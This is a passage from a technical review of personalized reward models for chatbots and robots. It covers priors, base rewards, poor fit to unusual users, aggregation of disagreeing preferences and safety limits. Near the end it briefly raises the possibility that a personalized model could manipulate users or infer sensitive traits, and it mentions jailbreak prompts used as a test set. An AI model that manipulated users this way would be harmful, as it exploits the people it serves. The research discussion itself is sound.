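| 10 | −0.43 | 0.33 |
| 20 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.85 | −0.43 |

Without a prior, the estimate for the user at −1 would average −1 from the first answer, but it would vary more from one set of answers to the next. For a typical user whose true value is +1, the mean squared error after ten answers is 0.10 without a prior and 0.05 with the wider prior. For the user at −1, the wider prior raises the error from 0.10 to 0.38.

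In this example, a prior reduces the error only for users whose squared distance from the mean is less than 2*v* + 1/*n*. With a variance of 0.25 and ten answers, about one person in eight is further from the mean than that, even if the prior describes the population perfectly. The user at −1 is four standard deviations below the mean. If the population matched the prior, about one person in 30,000 would be that far below it. If such users turn up more often than that, either the population contains a small group that the Gaussian misses, or the new users come from a different population.

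### Where each method keeps its prior

In MAML, the prior is centred on the starting weights, and its width depends on how far the gradient steps can move them. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, show that this is exact for linear regression with squared error. Stopping after *k* steps gives the same estimate as a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights. For a single weight, the variance of that prior is

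$$q = \frac{(1 - \alpha\lambda)^{-k} - 1}{\lambda}$$

where α is the step size and λ is the curvature of the loss. In the example above, λ is the number of answers. The table shows what happens to the user at −1 after ten answers, with a starting weight of +1 and a step size of 0.01.

| Gradient steps | Expected estimate | Variance of the equivalent prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.011 |
| 10 | −0.30 | 0.19 |
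| 40 | −0.97 | 6.7 |

The same ten answers can leave the estimate near the population's average or near the user's own value, depending only on when training stops. For neural networks, early stopping is less exactly equivalent to a prior, but taking few steps still keeps the weights near their starting values. Hejna and Sadigh take up to 40 steps and sometimes more, so a new user's data can override their prior fairly easily. MRM takes one small step, which probably amounts to a much tighter prior.

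In a low-rank model, part of the prior is in the rule for fitting the weights. PReF pulls the weights towards zero, but enough answers from the user will outweigh that pull. The rest of the prior is in the base rewards, which stay frozen when a new user arrives. However many answers the user gives, the fitted reward must be one that some choice of weights can produce. LoRe can produce a smaller set of rewards because its weights can't be negative. If all of its base rewards favoured longer replies, LoRe could not represent anyone who prefers short ones.

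A latent model has its prior in the encoder and in the penalty that pulls users towards a common distribution during training. The encoder learns from earlier users which patterns of answers should lead to which value of *z*, and then it too stays frozen. A user with an unfamiliar pattern of answers still gets some value of *z*, but training has never checked whether such a value is any good. (After posterior collapse, even familiar users all get the same reward.)

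### Slow adaptation and missing base rewards

More answers would eventually correct the estimate in the Gaussian example, but they would not help a user who cares about humour if none of the base rewards measures it. The weights would settle on whichever combination of base rewards correlates with humour, and accuracy would stop rising.

The ceiling depends on the correlation ρ between the score differences of the best available combination and those of the user's true reward. If these differences follow a joint bell curve and the user never makes a mistake, the highest accuracy the model can reach is

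$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.9 allows 86% accuracy, a correlation of 0.5 allows 67%, and with no correlation the model can only guess. The formula doesn't include the number of answers.

Plotting accuracy against the number of answers should therefore help distinguish the two problems. In Bose and colleagues' curves for new users, LoRe's accuracy rose steadily on all three datasets, while VPL's and PAL's barely improved. The latent descriptions of users in VPL and PAL hardly changed with more answers, which suggests that the models weren't using the extra information.

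Cai and colleagues instead found that all the methods improved with more answers. When answers were scarce, LoRe did worse than both VPL and GPO, a transformer that reads a user's earlier choices and predicts the next one. LoRe improved noticeably only with more answers. The two papers also report different accuracies for LoRe on PRISM, so we can't tell from their curves which methods learn slowly and which stop learning.

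Both sets of curves also average over users, so a rising average can hide people for whom the base rewards are missing something important. Reddit TLDR would allow a direct test, because each worker labelled thousands of pairs. An experimenter could fit a worker's weights on all of that worker's training pairs, then compare the resulting model with a reward model trained on that worker alone. If the separate model did clearly better, the base rewards would be the likely cause of the gap.

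A robot reward model that adapts all its weights has no fixed set of base rewards, so in principle it can learn any reward its network can represent. However, it can still be slow to unlearn what it learned from earlier tasks.

### Closing a door without the handle

Hejna and Sadigh conclude that pretraining can sometimes constrain the new reward too much. They saw signs of this in the Door Close sessions with a human user, where PEBBLE made progress by slamming the door while the pretrained reward favoured the handle.

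The evidence is thin, with one expert user, 100 questions and two policies for each method. Hejna and Sadigh offer slamming only as the likely explanation. Slamming should have been just as easy in the test with 200 computed answers, yet they report that PEBBLE learned no meaningful policy there on the reduced budgets. The policies also trained for twice as many steps between rounds of questions in the human sessions, which may have helped PEBBLE.

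With those 200 computed answers, a policy trained on the meta-learned reward closed the door as reliably as one trained on the true reward. The reward model seems to have adapted slowly and needed more answers. But computed answers contain no mistakes, so their quality may have mattered as much as their number.

It is also debatable whether the preference for the handle was an error. The benchmark checks only that the door ends up closed. The owner of a real door might well prefer the robot to use the handle, and the success rate doesn't measure that personal preference.

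Hejna and Sadigh expect that for a task far outside the training tasks, learning a reward from scratch would work better than adapting one, but they didn't test this. Their simpler experiments placed the new task among the old ones. The cheetah's training speeds ran from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second, and the test speed was 1.5. The point's unknown goal lay inside the square that its 16 training goals covered. Even for distant tasks, learning from scratch requires enough answers from the user. With a few hundred, PEBBLE, which learns from scratch, usually learned nothing on the Meta-World tasks. A user with little time may therefore have to choose between a slow start from the wrong prior and no progress.

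Policies seem to transfer less well than rewards. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MetaBFM, which meta-learns a policy on Meta-World's 45 training tasks. It matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on those tasks but failed on all five held-out ones. The researchers then gave it a new reward for reaching a hidden target, chosen from places the robot had already visited while exploring. MetaBFM adapted to this reward in all 50 environments, including the five where it had failed. It could use familiar movements to pursue an unfamiliar goal but couldn't produce new movements.

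On a new task, Hejna and Sadigh's reward model only has to score better behaviour higher. A policy then learns the movements by trial and error, and this division may explain why their method succeeded on held-out Meta-World tasks. The two experiments used different held-out tasks and gave the robot different information, so the contrast between them is only weak evidence for this explanation.

### The worst-served users on PRISM

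In language models, the clearest sign of trouble is that accuracy varies widely between users. MRM correctly predicts 64.9% of held-out comparisons for PRISM's unseen users, but only 37.9% for the tenth of users it serves worst, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Cai and colleagues found that the other methods did even worse on these users.

MRM tries to help such people by giving them more influence in the outer loop. It multiplies each user's query loss *L*ᵢ by a weight that grows with the loss:

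$$\tilde{L}_i = \sigma\left(\frac{L_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right) L_i$$

σ is the logistic function, τ is a threshold that separates harder users in the batch from easier ones, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes near the threshold. Cai and colleagues set τ so that half the users count as hard, and set γ to 0.5. Suppose a batch has two users with losses of 0.4 and 0.9, and the threshold is halfway between them. The weights are 0.38 and 0.62, so the harder user's loss counts 1.65 times as much.

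A more extreme setting, in which only the hardest tenth of each batch counted as hard, lowered accuracy both overall and for the worst-served users. Going from two users per batch to eight raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth but lowered it overall. The main experiments used two, which favours the average user.

The reweighting raised accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9% for unseen users in the worst-served tenth. It also raised accuracy for everyone by 0.4 points, so most of this small gain wasn't specific to the worst-served users it was meant to help.

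It isn't clear that users for whom the model's accuracy is below 50% are unusual. If a user answered at random, the model would be right 50% of the time on average. A lower score could mean that the user's tastes are the opposite of what the model predicts, or it could be chance, since PRISM's participants had only about six dialogues each and half of those were used for testing.

The last column of the table is calculated assuming that the model has a 65% chance of being right on every comparison from every user, and that each user has ten test comparisons.

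| Unseen users | MRM | MRM without reweighting | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-served 10% | 37.9% | 37.2% | 37.4% |
| Worst-served 20% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 43.7% |
| Worst-served 50% | 53.2% | 52.7% | 52.8% |
| All | 64.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |

Chance alone reproduces the whole pattern, even though the calculation treats all users as equally hard to predict. This result depends on the assumption of ten comparisons per user, but the paper counts dialogues, and one dialogue can supply several pairs. With 20 comparisons per user, the worst-served tenth would be at 46% by chance, and the gap between that and the actual figure would reflect real differences between people. With only four, the worst-served tenth would be at 21% by chance, which is lower than the actual figure.

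Reddit TLDR has nearly 1,900 test comparisons per worker, so luck hardly affects a worker's score. Cai and colleagues report lower accuracy for the hardest workers there too, but they mention below-chance results only for PRISM. This fits the explanation that the below-chance results come from short tests, though Reddit's workers had also been trained to judge alike, which could explain the difference too.

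A better check would rank PRISM's participants by accuracy on half of their test comparisons, then measure accuracy on the other half. Accuracy would stay low for people with unusual tastes but return to about 65% for those who ranked low by chance. MRM's reweighting has the same problem, because with so few comparisons per user, a high loss may reflect chance or careless answers. MRM then gives more influence to the least reliable data.

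### Users from a different population

In most of the language experiments, the unseen users are drawn at random from the same group as the seen users, so they don't differ systematically from the people the model trained on. Cai and colleagues report nearly the same accuracy for seen and unseen users. A test of population shift would hold out an entire category of users. With PRISM's profiles, for example, researchers could train a model on participants from some countries and test it on participants from others.

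Barreto and colleagues came close to testing users unlike the earlier ones when they used held-out reward models as users. Their personalized model usually did at least as well as the pooled one, so its base rewards covered much of what the held-out reward model rewarded. But reward models learn from broadly similar data and may differ less than people from different cultures do.

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) measured a larger shift for language models that choose how to respond to a user. The models performed considerably worse on a benchmark with unseen personas than on held-out data that resembled the training data. With standard reinforcement learning, one of the Hindi scores was 18 percentage points lower on the benchmark. Adding a reward that tied the model's choice of strategy to its internal representation of that strategy reduced the drop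 to 11 points. These results are for policies, so a reward model's performance might drop by more or less.

Moving from synthetic users to real ones is also a population shift. Bose and colleagues trained LoRe separately on each dataset, so its lower accuracy on real people doesn't measure the effect of this shift.

FSPO applied a prior learned from synthetic users to real users, and its win rate against the original model was 14 points lower with the real users than with synthetic ones. The judges and questions also changed, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the change in users. PReF's base rewards also came from simulated users, which may be why they seemed to leave out what some of its volunteers cared about.

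*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) addresses new preference distributions. Its inner loop trains a policy on the current reward for each training distribution, and its outer loop adjusts the reward model to reduce the preference loss across all of them. The method then uses the finished reward model, unchanged, to train a policy for a new distribution. Unlike few-shot methods, which aim for a reward that is easy to adapt, it aims for one that works widely without adaptation. It assumes that the old and new distributions all come from one larger distribution, so a case from outside that larger distribution would still be a problem.

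### Detecting a poor fit

A model that could detect when its prior was unsuitable could ask more questions or rely on something else. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives robots a way to detect this. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's possible objectives don't include distance from the table. An ordinary learner would treat the push as evidence for one of the objectives it does have, and so learn something false.

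Their robot estimates how well any of its objectives can explain what the person does. It assumes that a person chooses an input *u* with probability

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(u)}$$

where *C* is the cost of the resulting movement under objective θ. At β = 0 the person's input looks random, and as β grows it looks closer to perfect. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ. If no objective makes the push look sensible, β comes out low for all of them, and the robot changes its beliefs less.

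They tested this on demonstrations and physical corrections with a seven-jointed robot arm, and suggest that it applies to other kinds of input. For comparisons, the difference in reward would be multiplied by β before applying the logistic function. Suppose the model's rewards for the two options differ by one point in each of ten comparisons. If the user picks the higher-reward option in nine of them, the best estimate of β is 2.2, and if the user picks it in six, the best estimate is 0.4.

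LoRe's weights always add up to one, so they can't show that none of its base rewards suits a user. PReF's weights can shrink towards zero, and small weights after many answers would be a warning sign that its base rewards fit the user poorly.

A low β can also mean that the user is careless. Repeating a few questions would help to distinguish careless users from those with unusual tastes, because careless users should change their answers more often. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the reverse problem, that a robot may explain an unfamiliar wish fairly well with the objectives it has and treat the rest as noise. They expect this more often when the set of objectives is flexible, and think the only remedy is much more human input. By Cover's count, six weights can fit about 75% of all possible patterns of ten answers, so a six-weight model would often fit ten answers perfectly even if its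 base rewards were irrelevant to the user.

Hejna and Sadigh train the model until it gets 95% of the user's answers right. This rule works as a simple check of how well the prior fits the user, because a poor fit leads to more training steps away from the prior. That suits a user with an unfamiliar goal. But if a user with an ordinary goal makes mistakes in a quarter of the answers, the model can reach 95% only by learning many of those mistakes. Training then moves the model away from the prior, even though this kind of user would benefit most from keeping it.

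Detection can also work on single pairs. PrefO2O, for example, gives less weight to unfamiliar pairs. *PEARL* (2023), unrelated to the algorithm of the same name that Ballou and colleagues used, also transfers preference labels between robot tasks. Its reward model predicts a mean and an uncertainty for each reward, which makes training less sensitive to wrong labels.

### What to fall back on

For a chatbot, the obvious fallback is the pooled reward model, which is trained on all users, is already available, and needs no answers from the user. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) tested how well reward models choose among many candidate responses. On product reviews, a model trained for each user did worse than the pooled model. On another writing task, LaMP-5, the pooled model chose no better than chance, so it isn't always a safe fallback.

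General reward models also have limited accuracy on personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in all three domains. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate. One reward model with 20 billion parameters scored lower in every domain than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

In Kim and Kim's swap-guided method, the user variable has less influence on the reward when its signal is weaker. CODuel drops its prior when past students' choices show that it doesn't help. This protects against a prior that is wrong for students in general, but one unusual student would hardly affect the decision to drop it.

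The right fallback depends on why the fit is poor. If a user's answers are too noisy to learn from, the pooled model is a good fallback. It is the worst choice for the user at −1 in the Gaussian example, because it would move the estimate back to +1 and ignore every answer. That user needs a weaker prior and more questions. A user whose tastes fall outside the base rewards needs a more flexible model.

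A robot with a new task can't fall back on a single reward model pooled across earlier tasks, because an average of the rewards for opening drawers and closing windows doesn't describe any useful behaviour. Its fallback is to learn the reward from scratch, which took PEBBLE thousands of comparisons on Meta-World.

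## What changes when people disagree

A pooled reward model has to fit contradictory labels whether they come from different robot tasks or from users who disagree. In robotics, though, the engineer knows which task each comparison belongs to, and anyone can check a result such as whether a drawer is open. Mistaken answers about such results tend to average out as more people answer. If one chatbot user prefers a short reply and another prefers a long one, both are right about what they want, and more answers only give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer each.

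### A 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of users always prefer response A to response B, and 30% always prefer B. A pooled Bradley-Terry model fits their choices best when it gives A a 70% chance of winning, which requires scoring A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Because the model uses the same scores for everyone, it wrongly predicts that the 30% also prefer A.

Training a policy on this reward makes the split more lopsided. Language-model training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the best policy writes A exp(0.85/β) times as often as B. When β is 0.1, that is almost 5,000 times as often, so the 30% who prefer B almost never get it.

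With more than two options, the pooled model's ranking doesn't always match the majority's. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give every option its own score. In the table, 70% of users rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D, and 30% rank them B, C, D, A.

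| Response | Rank for the 70% | Rank for the 30% | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 70% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 77% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 43% |
| D | 4 | 3 | 10% |

A still beats B in 70% of direct comparisons, but the pooled model now scores B higher, because B always beats C and D. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it below second. However, whether A or B scores higher depends on which other responses happen to be in the data. Pooling also gives people a reason to lie. If the 70% who prefer A claimed to like B least, B's average win rate would fall to 30% and A would come first.

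Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose reading about it makes 70% of the students worse off by one point and the other 30% better off by ten. Including it gains students 2.3 points on average, but 70% of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

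Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when the differences between people act like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The differences in the Pell Grant example don't act this way, because the information matters far more to one group than to the other. *The Sign Estimator* reports the same kind of distortion, in which standard pooling can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

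### What unlinked answers can't reveal

To serve the 30% as well, a model has to learn which preferences occur together in the same person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that this can be impossible when each anonymous user answers a single two-way question. Suppose half the users like detail and the other half dislike it equally strongly. If *d* is the difference in reward between two responses for the first half, it is −*d* for the second, and the chance that a random user picks the first response is

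$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where σ is the logistic function. Every pair comes out even, exactly as it would if nobody cared about detail. No number of such answers can distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one.

Adding a third option can separate them. Suppose three responses have detail levels of 1, 0 and −1, and the two halves have weights of 3 and −3 on detail.

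| Response | Chosen by the divided users | Chosen by indifferent users |
|---|---|---|
| Very detailed | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Medium | 4.7% | 33.3% |
| Very brief | 47.6% | 33.3% |

When a person picks one response out of three, the choice gives two comparisons that are known to come from the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a more general theorem from econometrics, which applies when each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features. With unlimited users, and options that vary enough and don't depend on who is answering, choices among three options are enough to recover the whole distribution of users' weights.

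The third option helped less in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each user. Their method alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. For the two opposed personalities, accuracy was 58% for both with three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% with two-way choices. It reached 76% and 77% when the models were trained with users' types known. For the third personality, accuracy was 63% with three-way choices and 65% with two-way choices.

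Another solution is to collect many varied comparisons from each person. The number needed grows with the number of weights, which low-rank models keep small. LoRe, PReF and VPL all rely on comparisons grouped by user. Answers that aren't linked to a person can still be useful. In a synthetic test, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered individual preferences without annotator identities, given the correct model of how the annotators behave.

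Even a 70/30 result doesn't show that people have different tastes, because all three populations in the table would produce the same anonymous data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates lasting disagreement from wavering answers and from ties that a forced choice hides.

| Population | A chosen | Two people disagree | One person changes answer when asked again | "No preference", if allowed |
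|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 70% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers and picks A 70% of the time | 70% | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% don't mind | 70% | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Personalization helps only the first population. In the second, the variation is noise, and in the third, nobody would mind if everyone got A. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the third and fourth columns measures lasting disagreement, so researchers can detect it by asking the same people the same questions again. They can detect ties by letting people abstain. Most of the datasets in the earlier experiments were designed without repeated questions or abstentions.

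### Detecting disagreement without resolving it

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each option a range of scores instead of one. In one version the range is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left( \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}} \right)$$

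where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate should get a wide range.

One test of DPL used a public set of chatbot comparisons. Raters judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other, and the model's input didn't show which part a comparison came from. The share of the variation in scores explained by differences between responses (*r*²) was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower value for the mixture shows that DPL detected the conflict, although it was between two sets of instructions and not between two kinds of people.

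An engineer can use the spread to make the reward cautious, by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. For example, two responses that both average 1 point, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 2, would score 0.53 and −3.65 at the first percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. A cautious version of DPL lowered this to 13.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was two percentage points lower.

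The same caution is a drawback for personalization because it disfavors divisive responses, even ones the current user would love. Poddar and colleagues point out that DPL can't accurately predict a particular user's reward, because it has no input describing that user. The spread of its predictions also combines individual people's inconsistency with lasting disagreement between people, so a wide spread doesn't show that personalization would help.

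### Several rewards in one robot

Roboticists had studied unlabelled disagreement two years earlier. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, the shelf for cooked meals has some space, and the toy shelf is nearly empty. People disagree about which shelf is best, so a single reward fitted to all their answers would probably suit few of them.

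Myers and colleagues assume that *M* different rewards lie behind the answers, each a weighted sum of known features, and that reward *m* accounts for a share αₘ of them. The robot learns the rewards and their shares together, without knowing who answered. Each answer ranks *K* trajectories, and its probability is

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_m(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R_m(\xi_j)}}$$

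where ξ₁ is the favourite trajectory, ξ₂ the next and so on. The product treats a ranking as a series of choices, starting with the best of all *K* and continuing with the best of those left. The sum is outside the product, so a single reward has to explain the whole ranking.

Barring rare coincidences, unlimited rankings of *K* trajectories identify the rewards if

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

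Under this rule, each person ranks six trajectories if there are two rewards and eight if there are six. Ranking that many video clips is demanding. The rule guarantees success, but shorter rankings might also work. Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem needs only three options because it also uses how choices change as the options' features vary.

Myers and colleagues point out that one person can have several rewards. A driver who is usually timid may drive aggressively when in a hurry. Grouping answers by driver would be less work, but it would mix the two rewards. A single ranking avoids this because it comes from one moment. They report that their method needed less data than the alternatives in tests with a simulated lunar lander and a real Fetch robot. After learning the different rewards, the robot still has to find out which one applies to the person it is helping now.

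### Comparing rewards between people

Two people who share a robot may want the plates in different cupboards, and the robot can put them in only one. Suppose the first two columns of numbers show the rewards fitted to each person. The last column shows the second person's rewards multiplied by three.

| Place for the plates | First person | Second person | Second person, times three |
|---|---|---|---|
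| Low cupboard | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle cupboard | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| High cupboard | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

With the original rewards, the low cupboard has the highest total, at 4 points. With the multiplied rewards, the middle cupboard has the highest total, at 5. The second person's order of preference is the same in both columns.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scale of a person's rewards reflects how consistently that person answers. Someone whose reward for the high cupboard is 1.5 points above their reward for the low one picks the high one 82% of the time, and someone with a gap of 4.5 points picks it 99% of the time. Adding up people's rewards therefore gives more weight to the person who answers more consistently, who may not be the one who cares more.

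Protecting whoever loses most has the same problem. Chidambaram and colleagues propose minimizing the largest regret, which is how far a choice falls short of a person's or group's best option. With the original rewards, the robot would choose the low cupboard, because it leaves the second person 1.5 points short, while the middle one leaves the first person 2 points short. Once the second person's rewards are tripled, the low cupboard leaves them 4.5 points short, and the robot would choose the middle one. On simulated survey respondents from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73 under this rule, compared with 3.18 for a single policy trained on everyone. These figures are meaningful only if a point of reward is worth the same in every country.

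To compare how strongly different people care, an engineer has to make an assumption, for example that everyone's answers are equally noisy for a given strength of preference, or that everyone's best and worst options are equally far apart in value. VPL converts rewards to probabilities, which puts users on a similar numerical scale but can't show that they care equally.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model in which people gather evidence until it reaches a boundary and then answer, so strong preferences usually produce fast answers. If everyone has the same boundary, choices and response times together reveal the population's average preference, which anonymous choices alone can't. In reality, more cautious people have higher boundaries, so a cautious person with a strong preference can take as long as a hasty person with a weak one.

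Chatbots can often do without such comparisons when they answer, because each user gets a separate response. The scale still matters during training if many users share one policy. A household robot faces the problem both in training and in use. For some chores it can follow whoever gave the instruction, but where it puts the plates affects everyone in the household.

### How much personalization gains and costs

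*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets in which users disagree to very different degrees. The users in P-SOUPS are simulated and have opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The version of PersonalLLM used in the paper treats eight existing reward models as users. The Reddit TLDR users are the five workers who had labelled the most pairs.

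| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% reject the majority's choice | Users' agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% |
| Reddit TLDR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% |

According to the paper's abstract, performance differed between methods by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. This figure does not measure the gain from personalizing a pooled model. Some personalized methods also did badly. The weakest on every dataset put three of the user's earlier choices into a language model's prompt, and its accuracy was close to guessing.

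A separate reward model for each user did well, but the best method, which trains one reward model for everyone with a learned description of each user as an extra input, did up to 6% better. These results used thousands of comparisons per user, so they don't show how well personalization works with only ten answers. Dong and colleagues also tested new PersonalLLM users with 30 to 300 comparisons each. GPO, a transformer that reads a user's earlier choices, performed almost as well as individual models trained on full data, but it failed on P-SOUPS, where users disagreed most.

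On Reddit TLDR, nearly all the methods did about equally well. Dong and colleagues explain this by the room for personalization, which is the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the limit set by how consistently each user answers. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right at least 81% of the time for each of the five workers. The reward models in the earlier experiments reached about 70% on this dataset, with a different selection of workers. Learning the workers' shared preferences better might therefore improve accuracy more than learning their individual preferences.

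Personalization mattered more for one PersonalLLM user, who agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. An individual reward model captured that user's preferences, the pooled model did not, and the method that performed best on average captured them only partly.

The other headline figure, up to 20% "safety misalignment", comes from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that did well on safety and reasoning, then fine-tuned a copy for each user. The copies trained on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM predicted users' choices better but scored up to 20% lower on safety and reasoning. The copies trained on Reddit TLDR barely changed.

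The figure therefore measures a reward model's mistakes, not how often a personalized chatbot gives harmful answers. The loss is measured against the model before fine-tuning, so it also includes anything the model would have forgotten from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. FLoRA's drawer-closing robot had a similar problem when Marta and colleagues fine-tuned its whole reward model. Methods that keep most weights frozen may lose less, but Dong and colleagues tested only full reward models for individual users.

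### The dispute over personalized and aggregated preferences

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a model trained on average preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like caveats, the model learns to be direct. Someone in the minority on formality, length and style gets a poor fit on all three. The paper argues that personalization would help such people without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks.

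The evidence on reward models is less favourable. In most tests on PRISM, personalization gave little or no gain over the pooled model. Dong and colleagues found that it can also reduce performance on safety and reasoning. Whether everyone gains depends on the method and on how much people really disagree.

One objection to personalization is that society needs shared standards. If every user has a different model, regulators can't easily audit them all, and users can't expect equal treatment. Gârbacea replies that systems can personalize style and emphasis within fixed bounds while keeping the same commitments to accuracy and safety. Low-rank models would be easier to audit than a separate model for each user, because an auditor could examine a few base rewards and the range of weights users can have. People would still disagree about where to set the bounds.

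Critics also doubt that preferences are stable enough to learn. People's choices vary with their mood and the wording of the question, and what they say they want can differ from what they choose. Gârbacea answers that preferences about communication style are fairly stable, while those about urgency or risk should depend on the situation, so models should treat them differently. This is plausible, but it requires data from more than one session, because ten answers from a single session can't show whether a user will want the same thing next week.

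The most serious objection is about safety. A model that knows a user's values and weaknesses could manipulate that user more effectively, show only opinions the user already agrees with, or discourage the user from changing their mind. It might also infer health problems or political views from harmless-looking choices. Gârbacea replies that aggregation shapes people too, by making them more alike. She cites a study in which heavy use of language models was followed by a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. She considers the risks of personalization manageable with transparency, user control and independent audits.

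Her comparison shows that aggregation has drawbacks, but it doesn't make tailored manipulation any less dangerous, and the proposed safeguards are mostly untested. Her case is strongest for tone, length and level of detail, where a wrong guess does little harm and the user can easily correct it.

### Limits outside the personalized reward

Gârbacea would let models adapt style, format and technical level freely, but adapt on sensitive or value-laden topics only with safeguards. She would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm the same for everyone. Her test is whether a behaviour affects mainly the user or other people as well. The test also suits robots, because a robot's speed can affect a visitor who is in its way but has never answered a question about how fast it should move.

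How an engineer builds in the limit matters as much as what it covers. Suppose exceeding a speed limit costs a robot 5 points of reward. A user whose fitted reward rises by 2 points for faster movement gets a robot that obeys the limit, while one whose reward rises by 8 gets a robot that breaks it. The second user may simply have answered more consistently. A constraint avoids this:

$$\max_y \; r_i(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, y) \le c_{\max}$$

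Here *rᵢ* is user *i*'s reward, and *c* measures something like speed, force or harmfulness the same way for every user. The limit on *c* holds however large the reward is. Users can still ask for more caution. For example, a nervous owner can teach the robot to move slowly or keep its distance, because those preferences stay within the limit.

Physical limits are often easier to enforce than content rules. A robot's controller can read speed and force from sensors and cap both, regardless of how the reward model scores the action. Deciding whether a paragraph gives dangerous advice takes judgement, and a chatbot has to rely on another learned model for this, which can be wrong. Robots need such judgements too, because even a slow, gentle arm is dangerous if it hands medicine to a child.

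Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test supports keeping the chatbot's safety judgement separate. A reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness model did no better than chance at predicting which ordinary answers people found helpful, so it could serve only as a filter. A personalized reward could then choose among the responses that pass, and fine-tuning that reward for a user would leave the filter unchanged.
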